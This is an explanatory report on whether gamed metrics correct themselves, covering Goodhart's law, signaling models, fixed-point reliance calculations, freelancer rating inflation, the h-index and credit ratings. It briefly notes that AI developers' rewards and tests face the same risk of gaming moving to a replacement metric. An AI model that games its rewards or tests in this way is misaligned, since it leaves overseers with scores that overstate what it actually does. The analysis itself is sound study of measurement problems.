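# Do gamed metrics correct themselves? Lost information, abandonment and replacement

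## The argument that gamed metrics correct themselves

A gamed metric is a measurement whose scores people have learned to raise without improving the thing it stands in for. College grades in the United States are one example. Average grades at four-year public and non-profit universities rose by more than 16% between 1990 and 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Addressing the Grade Inflation Collective Action Problem*. Many employers have since stopped screening graduates by grades. In *Hiring Outlook*, an annual employer survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers, the share that screened by grade-point average fell from 73% in 2019 to 42% in the survey for 2026. Optimists infer from such cases that once people have gamed a metric, it stops being informative and those who relied on it turn elsewhere, which limits the damage.

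In this argument, the goal is what the users of a metric want, such as capable hires or cars that burn little fuel on the road. The users are the people who read the metric and act on it, such as employers, regulators and AI developers. They can seldom observe the goal when they make a decision, so they rely on the metric, also called a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in such as a grade average or a laboratory fuel test. The measured parties, such as students or carmakers, receive the scores and gain from high ones.

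Gaming a metric means raising the score in ways that do not serve the goal. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) survey the problem from economics to biology in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They distinguish actions that raise the score and serve the goal, actions that serve the goal without affecting the score, and actions that only raise the score. Rewarding the score shifts effort toward the last group, sometimes at the expense of useful work that the score misses. A student who studies harder becomes more capable and earns better grades, while one who seeks out lenient courses only earns better grades, though neither has cheated. John and colleagues put "gamed" in quotation marks because those being measured may simply be responding sensibly to the rewards.

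Information content and reliance are separate quantities. Information content is how much the metric reduces users' uncertainty about the goal, and it can be expressed as the share of variance explained. If that share is 0.25, differences in grades account for a quarter of the variation in capability among applicants; if it is zero, grades give an employer no information about capability. Reliance is how strongly users' decisions respond to the metric. An employer who halves the weight given to grades is discounting them, and one who ignores them altogether has abandoned them.

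### Goodhart's law

The idea that gamed metrics lose information is old. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, speaking at a conference in Sydney about money-supply targets that had stopped tracking inflation, said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The best-known version comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

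Goodhart's law holds that a regularity collapses under pressure, and Kay (2012), in *The law that explains the folly of bank regulation*, restated the idea as a target losing its "information content". Pessimists read the law as a warning about targets, but optimists can read it as the reason bad targets do not last. Neither Goodhart nor Strathern, in their wordings of the law, addressed whether people keep using a measure that is no longer good, or what happens to the thing they wanted.

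The psychologist Donald Campbell's law, which is arguably older than Goodhart's, concerns damage to the goal as well as to the statistic. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, quote his warning that heavy use of a social indicator in decisions makes it more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". If teachers drill pupils for a test, the scores become less informative and the pupils may also learn less. Those pupils do not recover any lost learning when an employer or ministry later stops using the scores.

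### The five premises

Getting from a collapsing regularity to a problem that cures itself takes five premises.

1. Gaming lowers the metric's information content. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, derive this in a model where people differ both in what they would naturally do and in how cheaply they can inflate it: as the stakes rise, scores reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural behavior. Inflation alone is not enough, however. If every grade rose by the same amount and none hit the ceiling, employers could rank applicants exactly as before. Besides the formal models, the evidence on this premise includes what happened to cover letters once applicants could have AI write them.

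2. Users notice. For that they must eventually see something of the goal, as an employer does who watches a recruit at work for a year. Even then the cause can be hard to make out. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that whoever selects the top scorers on any noisy measure selects partly for noise, so a few disappointing recruits with excellent grades do not prove that anyone gamed anything. Employers' reactions to inflated grades and to AI-written letters bear on this premise too, provided that other reasons for changing how they hire can be ruled out.

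3. Users are free to stop relying on the metric, and gain by doing so. An employer can drop a grade cut-off tomorrow, whereas a school cannot drop a test that the law prescribes. Freedom may also be worth little to a user who loses by moving first, or who would have to pay heavily for better information; John and colleagues give both as reasons why uninformative proxies linger. The evidence to look at is the set of metrics that stay in use although their users know about the gaming.

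4. A better signal is available, at a price users can pay. NACE reports that hiring on demonstrated skills has "partly supplanted" grades as a screening tool, which counts in favor. On the other side, a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima describes employers who face floods of entry-level applications and are turning back to grades for want of consistent criteria, just as AI makes good grades easier to get.

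5. Moving to that signal serves the goal again. High scores on the new metric cannot establish this, because the measured parties now have a reason to game the new metric. It takes an audit measure, a separate measurement of the goal that carries no reward and so gives little reason to game it. With one in hand, an observer can tell restoration, in which the goal itself fares better after the switch, from displacement, in which the gaming moves to the replacement. The history of monetary targets bears on this, as do the rewards and tests that AI developers use.

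The argument fails if any one of these five premises fails. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in about a third of cases. But they are not independent. A user who is harmed by bad decisions has more cause to notice gaming, more to gain from leaving and more reason to look for something better, so the premises will tend to hold or fail together, depending on the setting.

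The argument is strongest where the people who use a metric are harmed when it misleads them. Each employer only has to want accurate information and act on what it finds. Nobody has to diagnose what went wrong with grades, design a successor and persuade the rest of the economy to adopt it. Saunders makes this point most clearly in *Why Employers No Longer Trust College Degrees*: trust "migrated to private signals that are expensive to fake", such as supervised tests and paid trial periods, and "Nobody planned this." One of the essay's examples is Vista Equity Partners, an investment firm that gives a fifty-question aptitude test to applicants at the companies it owns. Vista guards this replacement for doubtful credentials too, and may ask for a second sitting under supervision if a score looks too good.

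Competition also pushes firms to correct gamed metrics. John and colleagues imagine a sales department that rewards its staff for the number of calls they make and so gets many short calls and few sales. If managers do not fix this on their own, falling profits will force them to, or the firm will fail and its metric will disappear with it. Employers may also correct for some gaming in advance. In the economic models that John and colleagues review, an employer does best to attach a weaker reward to a measure that staff can distort, and they offer this as the explanation for why so many firms pay fixed wages.

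Gaming also takes effort, and the measured parties lose their reason to inflate a score when users stop rewarding it. This gives the optimist a feedback loop in which gaming makes the metric less informative, users rely on it less, and gaming should then fall. The loop is plausible, but instead of ending in abandonment or an ungamed metric, it may just as well settle at a point where the measured parties game the metric somewhat and users trust it somewhat. It also depends on users suffering from their mistakes. John and colleagues expect the gap between proxy and goal to last longest and grow widest in institutions where those who set the metric face few constraints.

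Writers more often assume this argument than set it out in full. Many biologists treat any stable signal between animals as honest because they expect natural selection to have eliminated an unreliable one. Economists have tended to take the existence of a business practice as evidence that it is the best available. John and colleagues connect both habits to equilibrium analysis, which studies a system after every adjustment is complete. But a firm observed today may still be adjusting, with a new way of gaming its metrics that the market has not yet had time to punish. Critics of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who has described a gradual drift toward whatever is easy to measure, rely on the same assumption.

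Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) also contains a version of this argument. According to Newfield's essay *The Limits of the Numerical* (2015), Power found governance by metrics inadequate and suggested that it would soon run its course. Newfield calls this the book's one false note, arguing that when an audit fails to cut waste or costs, the response is always more audit. The essay counts no cases, so "always" is too strong. But the objection identifies a real weakness in the argument, since a user can notice that a metric has failed and conclude that the remedy is more measurement of the same kind.

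### Three meanings of "self-limiting"

People who make this argument mostly leave its steps unstated, so it is often unclear what they think has a limit. It could be reliance, meaning that users eventually stop acting on the gamed metric. It could be gaming effort, meaning that the measured parties put less total effort into raising scores by useless means, whichever metric they aim at. Or it could be the harm to the goal, meaning that the shortfall in what users wanted stops growing and then shrinks. The drop in screening by grades is direct evidence about reliance, but it doesn't show how hard students now work at looking good on whatever replaced grades, or whether employers are hiring better people.

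In an invented example, a software firm receives 200 applications a year, half of them from capable programmers, and hires 20 people based on an online coding test. In the first year, 16 of the 20 are capable. Then the questions leak, and each applicant spends 40 hours memorizing answers, a total of 8,000 hours a year that teaches nobody to program. By the third year, only 10 of the 20 recruits are capable, about as many as the firm would get by choosing applicants at random, and the firm notices and scraps the test.

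The optimist is right so far, since reliance on the coding test has fallen to zero. The firm now asks for a portfolio of past projects. In the fourth year this works as well as the test once did, and 16 of the 20 recruits are capable again. Applicants then learn of the change and put their 40 hours into buying and polishing projects they did not write. By the sixth year the firm is back to 10 capable recruits, and applicants again waste 8,000 hours a year. Someone who tracked only the use of the coding test would record a metric that was gamed, found out and dropped, but apart from one good year after the switch, neither the gaming effort nor the harm to the goal has been limited.

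Gaming effort can also fall without any benefit to the goal. If the firm had stopped using signals in the third year and chosen applicants at random, applicants would have had nothing to game and would have saved their 8,000 hours, but the firm would still have hired about 10 capable people out of 20.

John and colleagues retell a worse case from Hanoi, where French colonial officials trying to reduce the number of rats in 1902 ended up paying a bounty for each tail. Residents cut off tails and let the rats go, and some began to breed rats for the money. When the officials ended the program, they immediately stopped relying on the tail count, and residents no longer had a reason to farm tails. But the breeders released their now worthless rats, and the city's rat population surged.

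## How gaming changes what a signal tells its users

When a metric is gamed, its users may lose all the information it gave them, or none of it. The loss depends on how the ability to game is distributed among the measured parties, and on whether the scale leaves room for higher scores.

### When everyone inflates equally

Suppose three job applicants would score 50, 60 and 70 on a test without gaming it. Each takes the same course in test tricks, which adds 10 points and teaches nothing useful, so they score 60, 70 and 80. The ranking is unchanged, and an employer who needs to know how good each applicant is, perhaps to set a salary, can subtract 10 from every score. The applicants have wasted time and money, but the employer has lost no information.

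To subtract the inflation, the employer has to know its size, which may vary between the groups being compared. Gans and Kominers (2026, *What Does A Grade Mean?*) find that when each course sets its own cut-offs without a common anchor, ordinary letter grades do not separate the difficulty of a course from the standards of its graders. Lenient grading can therefore preserve the ranking within a course and still confuse an employer who compares graduates of different courses.

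Equal inflation does users no harm, but it counts against the argument that gaming limits itself. Employers lose no information, so they have no reason to drop the test. As long as they use it, any applicant who skips the course falls 10 points behind, so the waste can continue indefinitely.

### When gaming costs the less capable more

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained how a signal can stay informative even though anyone can acquire it. In his main example, employers are hiring from two kinds of workers, one producing 1 unit and the other 2, and cannot tell them apart. Education does not affect productivity in this example, but an amount y of it costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers only y/2.

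Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting that education costs a less productive worker 1.5, leaving 0.5, which is worse than the 1 available without it. It costs a more productive worker 0.75, leaving 1.25, which is better than 1. Only the more productive workers get the education, so employers find they were right to pay educated workers more. The same happens with any threshold between 1 and 2.

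Spence calls it a critical assumption that a signal costs less for more capable people. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same decision. For example, if education level y cost every worker y/2, all of them would reach the threshold, and employers would be paying 2 for workers of average productivity. A signal that once separated people can therefore fail when a new tool makes it easy for everyone to produce, as may have happened to cover letters once AI could write them.

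A signal that works perfectly can still be very wasteful. The more productive workers in the example spend 0.75 to gain 1. If they make up half of all workers, employers with no signal would pay everyone the average of 1.5, so both groups would be better off if nobody got educated.

Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, calculate how much people waste this way, as a share of what they would gain if they could prove their quality at no cost. In a standard family of models, the share is a/(a + b). Here a is the percentage by which the reward rises when perceived quality rises by 1%, and b is the percentage by which the cost of a given signal falls when actual quality rises by 1%. In the textbook version, both equal 1, so people waste half the gain.

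More competition raises the share of their potential gain that people use up in pursuing it, but higher stakes and harder tests don't change that share. Under simple assumptions, N candidates for a single prize use up (N − 1)/N of what they stand to gain, or 90% with ten candidates. When a test becomes harder, people aim for lower scores but each point takes more effort, and the two effects cancel.

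Employers in Spence's model also learn from experience, as optimists expect. They hire people, see how productive they are and adjust the wages they offer for each level of education. But this process can reach an equilibrium in which education predicts productivity accurately, so further experience only confirms the employers' beliefs. Employers then have no reason to abandon the signal, however much effort workers put into it.

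### When some people are better at gaming

Users do lose information when some people are better at gaming than others for reasons unrelated to their quality. For example, if two applicants would honestly score 60 and two would score 70, and one in each pair knows how to add 10 points, the scores are 60, 70, 70 and 80. An employer can be sure about the top and bottom applicants, but can't tell which of the two who scored 70 is the good applicant and which is the weaker one who gamed the test. The score now explains half of the variation in quality. Subtracting the average inflation of 5 points doesn't help, because each score was inflated by either 0 or 10.

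Spence's mechanism fails here because one number reflects two traits, and a high score can come from either. Product reviews have this problem because some sellers buy fake ones and others do not. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, model Amazon shoppers who judge products by their reviews and by how far they trust those reviews. In their simulations, fake reviews shift sales from honest to dishonest sellers and harm shoppers, mainly by misleading them into worse purchases. Mistrust also leads to bad purchases, but sellers have to compete harder on price when ratings carry less weight, which largely offsets that harm.

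### When scores hit a ceiling

Even equal inflation destroys information if the scale has a maximum. Suppose four students deserve 80, 90, 95 and 100 on a scale that stops at 100, and each adds 10 points. They end up with 90, 100, 100 and 100. Employers can still identify the weakest student but cannot tell the other three apart.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) includes a small model of an extreme case in which the signal has only two values. To illustrate, suppose that half of all applicants are qualified, and that all of them hold a certificate. Unqualified applicants can get one too, at a cost equal to 30% of the benefit of being treated by employers as certainly qualified. The only stable outcome is that everyone holds a certificate. Employers know this, so they give each holder a 50% chance of being qualified, as they would if certificates did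 not exist.

Unqualified applicants still buy certificates, because an applicant without one would be revealed as unqualified, losing 0.5 to save 0.3. Gaming is therefore as high as it can be, even though employers learn nothing from the certificates. This breaks the optimist's feedback loop, in which gaming falls once the metric stops being useful to its users.

### How far reliance falls

Most metrics are neither perfectly reliable nor worthless, so the practical question is how far users will discount them. The main model in Frankel and Kartik's 2021 paper makes it possible to calculate this for the case in which people differ in gaming ability. Each person has a quality η (eta) and a gaming ability γ (gamma), and receives the score

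x = η + mβγ

The number β (beta) measures how much users rely on the scores. When one person scores a point higher than another, users estimate that person's quality to be β points higher and reward them accordingly. The number m represents how easy scores are to fake or how much is at stake. People therefore inflate their scores more when they are better at gaming, when users rely more on the scores, and when m is larger. If users ignored the scores, nobody would have a reason to game them, and each score would equal the person's quality.

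The term mβγ comes from people weighing costs against rewards. Suppose inflating a score by b points costs b²/(2mγ), so each point costs more than the last. The next point costs b/(mγ) and earns β. People keep inflating the score until the two are equal, at b = mβγ.

Once users have found out how good people are, they can fit a straight line that predicts quality from scores. The slope of that line shows how much the data justify relying on the scores. The line's constant term removes the average inflation, so only differences in gaming cause errors.

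Now measure quality and gaming ability in units that give each a variance of 1, and assume that they are uncorrelated. Quality then contributes 1 to the variance of the scores and gaming contributes m²β². The slope of the best line is the covariance between score and quality, which is 1, divided by the variance of the scores:

slope = 1/(1 + m²β²)

With these units, the slope is also the share of the variance in quality that the score explains.

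A naive user would estimate the slope before anyone had a reason to game, find that it was 1, and rely on the scores fully. People would then start gaming. At m = 2, the new data would justify a slope of only 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. But if users cut their reliance to 0.2, people would game less and the scores would deserve more trust again. Users have no reason to make further changes only at a fixed point, where the slope they use is the one that the resulting data justify. That requires β = 1/(1 + m²β²), or

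β + m²β³ = 1

At the fixed point, reliance equals the share of variance explained. The table is this report's own calculation from this equation, not a result that Frankel and Kartik published. Its last two columns apply to a person whose gaming ability is 1.

| m | Reliance, and share of variance explained (β) | Gaming per unit of ability (mβ) | Cost of gaming if m is ease of faking | Cost of gaming if m is stakes |
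|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.15 | 4.5 |

As m rises from 2 to 30 in this model, reliance falls by four-fifths but gaming triples. Users respond to the loss of information, as optimists expect, but not by enough to offset the stronger temptation to game. If g is gaming per unit of ability, the fixed-point equation becomes m = g + g³. Gaming therefore increases with m without limit, but slowly, roughly with the cube root of m when m is large.

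Discounting still prevents a lot of gaming. If users kept relying fully on the scores at m = 30, gaming per unit of ability would be 30 instead of 3. People may game most where it does users the least harm. If everyone has the same gaming ability, users can subtract the inflation and never need to discount the scores, so gaming per unit of ability is also 30.

Whether the measured parties also waste more depends on what m stands for. If m is the ease of faking, a higher m means more inflation, but each point costs less to fake, and beyond m = 2 the total cost falls. If m is the stakes, faking is as hard as before but a good score is worth more, so people spend more on faking. The cost of faking b points is then b²/2, which rises from 0.5 to 4.5 in the table. The two columns use different units, so only the trend within each is meaningful. A new tool for faking and a bigger prize can have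 the same effect on scores and on users' information, but opposite effects on how much people waste.

The stakes also depend on how many people use the metric. Frankel and Kartik (2019) point out that showing people's scores to additional observers can make the scores less informative for existing ones. The effect should work in reverse. Suppose ten employers use a test and m is 10, then eight of them drop it and m falls to 2. For the two that remain, the share of variance explained rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Employers who abandon a metric make it more useful to those who keep it, which makes complete abandonment less likely.

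Users may not settle at the fixed point. If they re-estimate the slope every year from the latest scores and adopt the new value in full, their reliance swings back and forth forever when m is above 2. At m = 10, it ends up alternating between about 0.99 and 0.01. In a year when users ignore the scores, nobody games them, so the data look excellent. Users then trust the scores almost completely again, people game them heavily, and users stop relying on them.

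Cautious users do better. If they move only halfway to the new estimate each year, β falls from 1 (full reliance) to 0.50, 0.27 and 0.20, and then stays close to 0.2. Someone observing a market of impatient users in a bad year could easily mistake the low reliance for permanent abandonment.

### Why discounting beats abandonment

Users with no other signal should discount a gamed score instead of ignoring it. In the model, their expected squared error is

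(1 − β)² + m²β⁴

The first part is the error from giving too little weight to real differences in quality, and the second is the error from rewarding gaming. Users who ignore the scores have to treat everyone as average, which gives an error of 1. At m = 2, users at the fixed point have an error of 0.50.

Users who relied fully on the scores at m = 2 would have an error of 4, four times what they would have with no scores. Abandoning a gamed metric therefore helps people who trust it far too much, which at m = 2 means those whose reliance is above about 0.69. But they would do better still by reducing their reliance to a sensible level.

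The advantage of discounting shrinks as gaming gets worse but never disappears. The error at the fixed point is 1 − β, which is 0.8 at m = 10 and 0.9 at m = 30, still less than 1. Frankel and Kartik note that every fixed point does better than ignoring the data, even when quality and gaming ability are correlated.

Gaming does limited harm to the decisions of users who discount the metric correctly, because they never do worse than if the metric did not exist. Lost information alone therefore does not explain why anyone would stop using a metric completely. When users do stop, something else is probably involved, such as the cost of collecting the scores or the arrival of a better signal.

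A government that also cares about the effort people waste on gaming has more reason to restrict a score. But if it can control how much weight users give the score, a little weight is better than none, because near zero, accuracy rises in proportion to the weight, while the effort wasted on gaming rises only with the square of the weight. A ban can make sense if the government cannot control the weight and the alternative is the fixed point, with all its gaming.

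### The value of committing to use a score less

At the fixed point, users make the best use of the scores they receive, taking the amount of gaming as given. But their reliance on the scores causes the gaming. Frankel and Kartik's main result is that users who can announce a rule in advance and stick to it should rely on the scores less than at the fixed point, even though the data will then seem to justify relying on them more.

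At m = 2, the best committed value of β is about 0.42, compared with 0.50 at the fixed point. Gaming per unit of ability falls from 1 to about 0.84, and the share of variance the scores explain rises from 50% to 59%. Users do not fully use the better scores, but their expected squared error still falls from 0.50 to 0.46.

The reason is that a small step down from the fixed point barely increases users' error, since they start from the slope that best suits their data, where the error curve is flat. The data, however, improves roughly in proportion to the size of the step. Users who go too far lose more by neglecting good information than they gain from reduced gaming.

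The benefit in this example stays modest at higher values of m. Commitment lowers the error from 0.80 to 0.77 at m = 10 and from 0.90 to 0.88 at m = 30. The benefit can be much larger if the best gamers tend to have the lowest quality. Frankel and Kartik suggest this may be true of sellers who buy fake reviews, since an unscrupulous seller may also cut corners on the product. In some settings where the negative correlation is close to perfect, users at the fixed point do hardly better than if they ignored the data, while users who can commit get almost everything right.

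Competing users cannot keep such a commitment. Suppose that all colleges agree to set β at 0.42 when m = 2. Each can see that the scores now justify 0.59. A small college that switches to 0.59 has no noticeable effect on how students prepare, and its error falls from 0.46 to 0.41. But if every college switches, students respond, and repeated adjustment takes the colleges back toward the fixed point, where the error is 0.50. Frankel and Kartik similarly point out that a bank that deliberately underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage to its competitors.

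Competition, which optimists expect to correct gamed metrics, punishes users who trust a score more than the data justify. But it also punishes those who trust it less than the data justify, even though in Frankel and Kartik's model doing so would make the score better for everyone. A dominant search engine, by contrast, benefits directly from responding less to features that websites can manipulate, because websites adapt to its own ranking rule. Where there are many competing users, Frankel and Kartik suggest that government intervention could reduce their response to the score.

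Commitment can be even more valuable when scores hit a ceiling. In the certificate example, employers could agree to treat people with a certificate as having a 65% chance of being qualified and people without one as having a 35% chance. The gap of 0.3 is no more than the cost of a fake, so unqualified people gain nothing by buying one. Only qualified people then hold certificates, and the expected squared error falls from 0.25 to about 0.12. But any employer can see that the certificates are perfectly accurate and will be tempted to treat them that way. If enough do, the faking will start again.

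### When gaming makes a score more informative

These calculations assume that users don't care how good someone is at gaming the metric. A natural experiment in Brazil suggests that this can be wrong. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar students who took the same standardized test either as a low-stakes exam for school accountability or as a high-stakes admission exam for the country's top universities. The score gap between high- and low-income students was wider on the high-stakes exam, which is consistent with wealthier students preparing for the test. Yet the higher stakes made the scores more informative about how students later did in college.

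One possible explanation is that whatever helps students prepare for a test, such as diligence or support at home, also helps them in college. Suppose colleges value gaming ability (γ) half as much as the quality that shows up without preparation (η). Their ideal score is then η + 0.5γ. If nobody games, the score is η and leaves out gaming ability, which colleges also value. As gaming per unit of ability rises from 0 to 0.5, the score gets closer to the ideal. Only above 0.5 does more gaming make the score less informative.

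Gaming therefore makes a metric less informative once the score gives more weight to gaming ability than users do. If users don't care about gaming ability at all, any gaming has this effect. That is probably close to the case for fake reviews, but it may not be for exam preparation. The Brazilian result concerns only how well scores predict college outcomes. A university that wants to find talented students whose families cannot pay for preparation may still object to the wider gap between rich and poor.

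Frankel and Kartik extend their model to users who care about both traits. Users who put enough weight on gaming ability should rely on the score more than they do at the fixed point. The threshold is equal weight on the two traits at m = 2, and about 83% weight on gaming ability at m = 30.

The model also treats all effort to raise a score as useless. If users value some of that effort, they may want to rely more heavily on the score to encourage it, even though this makes the score less informative about natural ability.

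Another restriction is that users can only follow linear rules, in which each extra point has the same effect on the reward. In slides for a talk on the paper, Frankel and Kartik (2020) say nonlinear rules typically do better, but they defend linear rules as simpler and easier to commit to. Real users often apply a cut-off or hand out a fixed number of places, and people may respond differently to those rules.

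*Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) compares markets in which scores set prices, such as wages or credit terms, with markets in which scores decide who gets one of a fixed number of places. Where scores set prices, making a metric somewhat harder to game can increase gaming if gameable differences dominate the scores. For example, if a reform halves the effect of gaming on the score but raises users' reliance on the score from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward for the same amount of gaming rises from 0.2 to 0.25.

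When rank decides who gets a place, users' trust in the scores does not affect the incentive to game them. Making the metric harder to game therefore always reduces average gaming, but discounting the scores does nothing to discourage it. If a software firm gives its 20 jobs to the 20 applicants with the highest test scores, an applicant has the same reason to memorize leaked answers whether the firm trusts the test a lot or hardly at all.

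## Why metrics known to be gamed stay in use

Users are best off discounting a gamed metric, but some metrics stay influential for years after their faults are widely known. John and colleagues expect this mainly where users face little pressure, from competition or anything else, to correct their mistakes.

They add that a lasting proxy failure may itself be a sign that such pressure is weak. Taken alone, that would make the claim impossible to refute, since any metric that survived would count as proof that its users were under too little pressure. A fair test has to establish whether the users who rely on a bad signal bear the loss, and how soon, before looking at whether the metric survived.

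A gamed metric can stay in use when the people who choose it do not bear the losses it causes. The owner of a small software firm who hires a weak programmer because of a test score bears the loss within months, but a personnel manager at a large company who makes the same mistake passes most of it to another department. John and colleagues retell an apocryphal story about Soviet planners who rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got millions of flimsy ones. When the planners switched to rewarding weight, the factory made one immense nail. Paying customers would have refused both, but the planners did not have to use the nails.

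Delay can weaken the pressure even in a competitive market. At the American bank Wells Fargo, another of John and colleagues' examples, sales incentives led staff to open accounts for customers without their knowledge. The bank could count the new accounts at once, but it paid for the scandal years later.

### What keeps users from leaving

Some users never see enough outcomes to check whether a metric still tracks its goal. Employers do not find out how the applicants they rejected would have performed, and investors in safe bonds may wait years for a default. Suppose that one in 1,000 top-rated bonds defaults each year, and that rating agencies then relax their standards until three in 1,000 do. If defaults are independent, an investor with 100 such bonds has a 90% chance of a year without any default under the old standards and a 74% chance under the new ones. The investor would still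 see no defaults in most years, even though the risk had tripled. Real defaults cluster in bad times, which makes a year without defaults even weaker evidence that the standards have held.

Other users know that a metric is poor, but a law or contract requires them to follow it. Many bond funds have a mandate that allows the manager to buy only bonds above a certain credit rating. Departing from a fund's stated policies can be expensive. Baghai, Becker and Pitschner (2022), in *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income*, cite a lawsuit in which investors accused the brokerage firm Schwab of departing from the stated policies of one of its funds. Schwab paid $119 million to settle.

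People who have to coordinate also need a figure that others accept. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, argues that managing by numbers becomes harder to avoid as an organization grows, because no manager can keep all of its workings in mind. A reader's comment on the essay, drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, adds that a grade can be used in many settings, unlike a full account of a student's work. An employer can replace grades with its own test without asking anyone, but a fund that invents its own measure of risk has to convince investors who want to compare it with other funds. This makes it hard for a fund to abandon the shared measure until others do too. Some writers on AI expect institutions to become similarly locked in where they come to depend on AI systems that pursue measurable targets.

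Many metrics cost their users nothing, while a replacement may be expensive. Suppose a firm hires 20 people a year using free test scores, and 12 of them turn out to be capable. Paid work trials for 40 finalists, at $5,000 each, would raise that number to 16. The trials would cost $200,000, so they make sense only if each of the four additional capable recruits is worth more than $50,000 to the firm. Otherwise the firm does better to keep the test, even if it knows that applicants game it.

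Finally, some users gain from inflated scores. If a regulator requires less capital against highly rated securities, a bank benefits from a generous rating even when its own analysts think the security is risky. The bank then has good reason to keep quiet about the inflated rating.

### Rating inflation on a labor platform

In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online marketplace where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and data entry. When a job ends, the employer rates the freelancer from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in the four other online marketplaces for which they obtained data.

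Filippas and colleagues estimated that most of the rise in freelancers' star ratings was inflation rather than better work. They trained a statistical model to predict ratings from the comments written in the earliest quarter of their data, then applied it to later comments. By the beginning of 2016, employers were giving an average of 4.86 stars, but their comments would have earned 4.25 under the old standards. On this basis, about two-thirds of the increase was inflation. When they trained the model on later comments, the estimate was 57%. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

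The platform also asked employers for private feedback, which it promised not to show to freelancers or other employers. About 15% said they would probably or definitely not hire the freelancer again, yet fewer than 4% of public ratings in that period were three stars or lower. Among employers who would definitely not rehire the freelancer, 28% publicly gave four stars or more. The platform later asked for private scores on a ten-point scale, and these fell over nine months while public ratings for the same jobs rose.

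These employers knew that ratings were inflated because they were inflating them. An honest bad rating protects the next employer, but the employer who gives it may face an angry freelancer or feel guilty about harming someone's prospects. In March 2015 the platform began publishing averages of the private scores. It updated an average only after five new scores, so that freelancers could not easily tell who had given which score. The private scores started to rise immediately, although the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Because the new system largely protected employers from retaliation, Filippas and colleagues attribute much of the inflation to employers' reluctance to harm freelancers. They concede that freelancers may also have begun to press for high private scores once these affected their chances of work.

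Freelancer ratings did not correct themselves, even though an employer who hires a poor freelancer because of a five-star average bears the loss, probably within weeks. This is because an employer who rates honestly improves the information only for others. Pressure on users restrains inflation only if the people harmed by a bad metric can also repair it, and a single employer could only trust the ratings less.

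The ratings became less informative. Filippas and colleagues estimate that lasting differences between freelancers explained 68% of the variation in scores in 2007 and 30% in 2016. They assume that the spread of ability stayed the same. Their method also makes scores look more consistent when freelancers have few jobs per quarter, so part of the decline could come from freelancers taking on more jobs.

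Even heavily inflated ratings can be useful. Filippas and colleagues illustrate their model with a market in which half the workers are good and produce good work 80% of the time, while the rest produce it 20% of the time. If all employers rate honestly, a good rating means an 80% chance that the worker is good. If half of the dissatisfied employers give good ratings anyway, that chance falls to 60%. But a bad rating still means a 20% chance that the worker is good, because only dissatisfied employers give bad ratings.

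In this model, inflation eventually stops. As good ratings become less informative, a bad rating harms a worker less by comparison, so employers have less reason to lie. In a version of the model where employers always report disastrous work, bad ratings go increasingly to the worst workers as inflation spreads. This makes a bad rating more damaging and can weaken the effect that stops inflation.

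### The h-index

A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the index in 2005, and it now influences hiring, promotion and funding decisions. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) tested how well it tracks the judgment of other scientists. The study ranked 1,000 of the most cited researchers in each of four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics) by h-index and compared this with their ranking by number of major awards, such as Nobel Prizes and memberships of national academies.

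Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement, is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019 across all fields and two citation databases. For physics in one of the databases, it fell from 0.34 in 2010 to zero in 2019. The index also became worse at predicting which scientists would have awards five years later.

Koltun and Hafner link the decline to longer author lists. The highly cited physicists in their data averaged 121 coauthors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019. Large physics collaborations list every member on every paper, and each member receives full credit for all the citations. The collaborations may have reasons other than gaming for this practice, but it damages the index as gaming would. These collaborations do not fully explain the decline, which remained when Koltun and Hafner excluded researchers who averaged more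 than 100 coauthors per paper.

The result for physics probably overstates the problem for an ordinary hiring committee. A study of the most cited scientists will include many members of giant collaborations, who can rank that high because of papers they share with thousands of others. Most applicants for a university post write papers with far fewer authors.

A better measure was available and took little extra work to calculate. If each paper's citations are divided by its number of authors before the index is calculated, the agreement with awards stays about the same, at 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019. Leo Egghe had described this version in 2008. Koltun and Hafner think the standard index survives because it is convenient, as a single number that is easy to interpret and works at any career stage. But the adjusted version is just as convenient. The standard index has the further advantages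 that scientists already know it and the main citation databases display it.

Research institutions that sign the Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment, published in 2022, commit to abandoning "inappropriate uses" of the h-index. That wording leaves room for other uses, and committee members can still easily look the number up. They also face little pressure to stop using it, because they do not pay the salary of a disappointing recruit and may need a decade to recognize one.

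### Credit ratings in financial rules

A credit rating is an agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. According to *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (Soroushian, 2016), the US Securities and Exchange Commission began in 1975 to designate certain agencies whose ratings counted for regulatory purposes. Financial institutions could then meet some rules, such as those on how much capital they needed, by holding highly rated assets.

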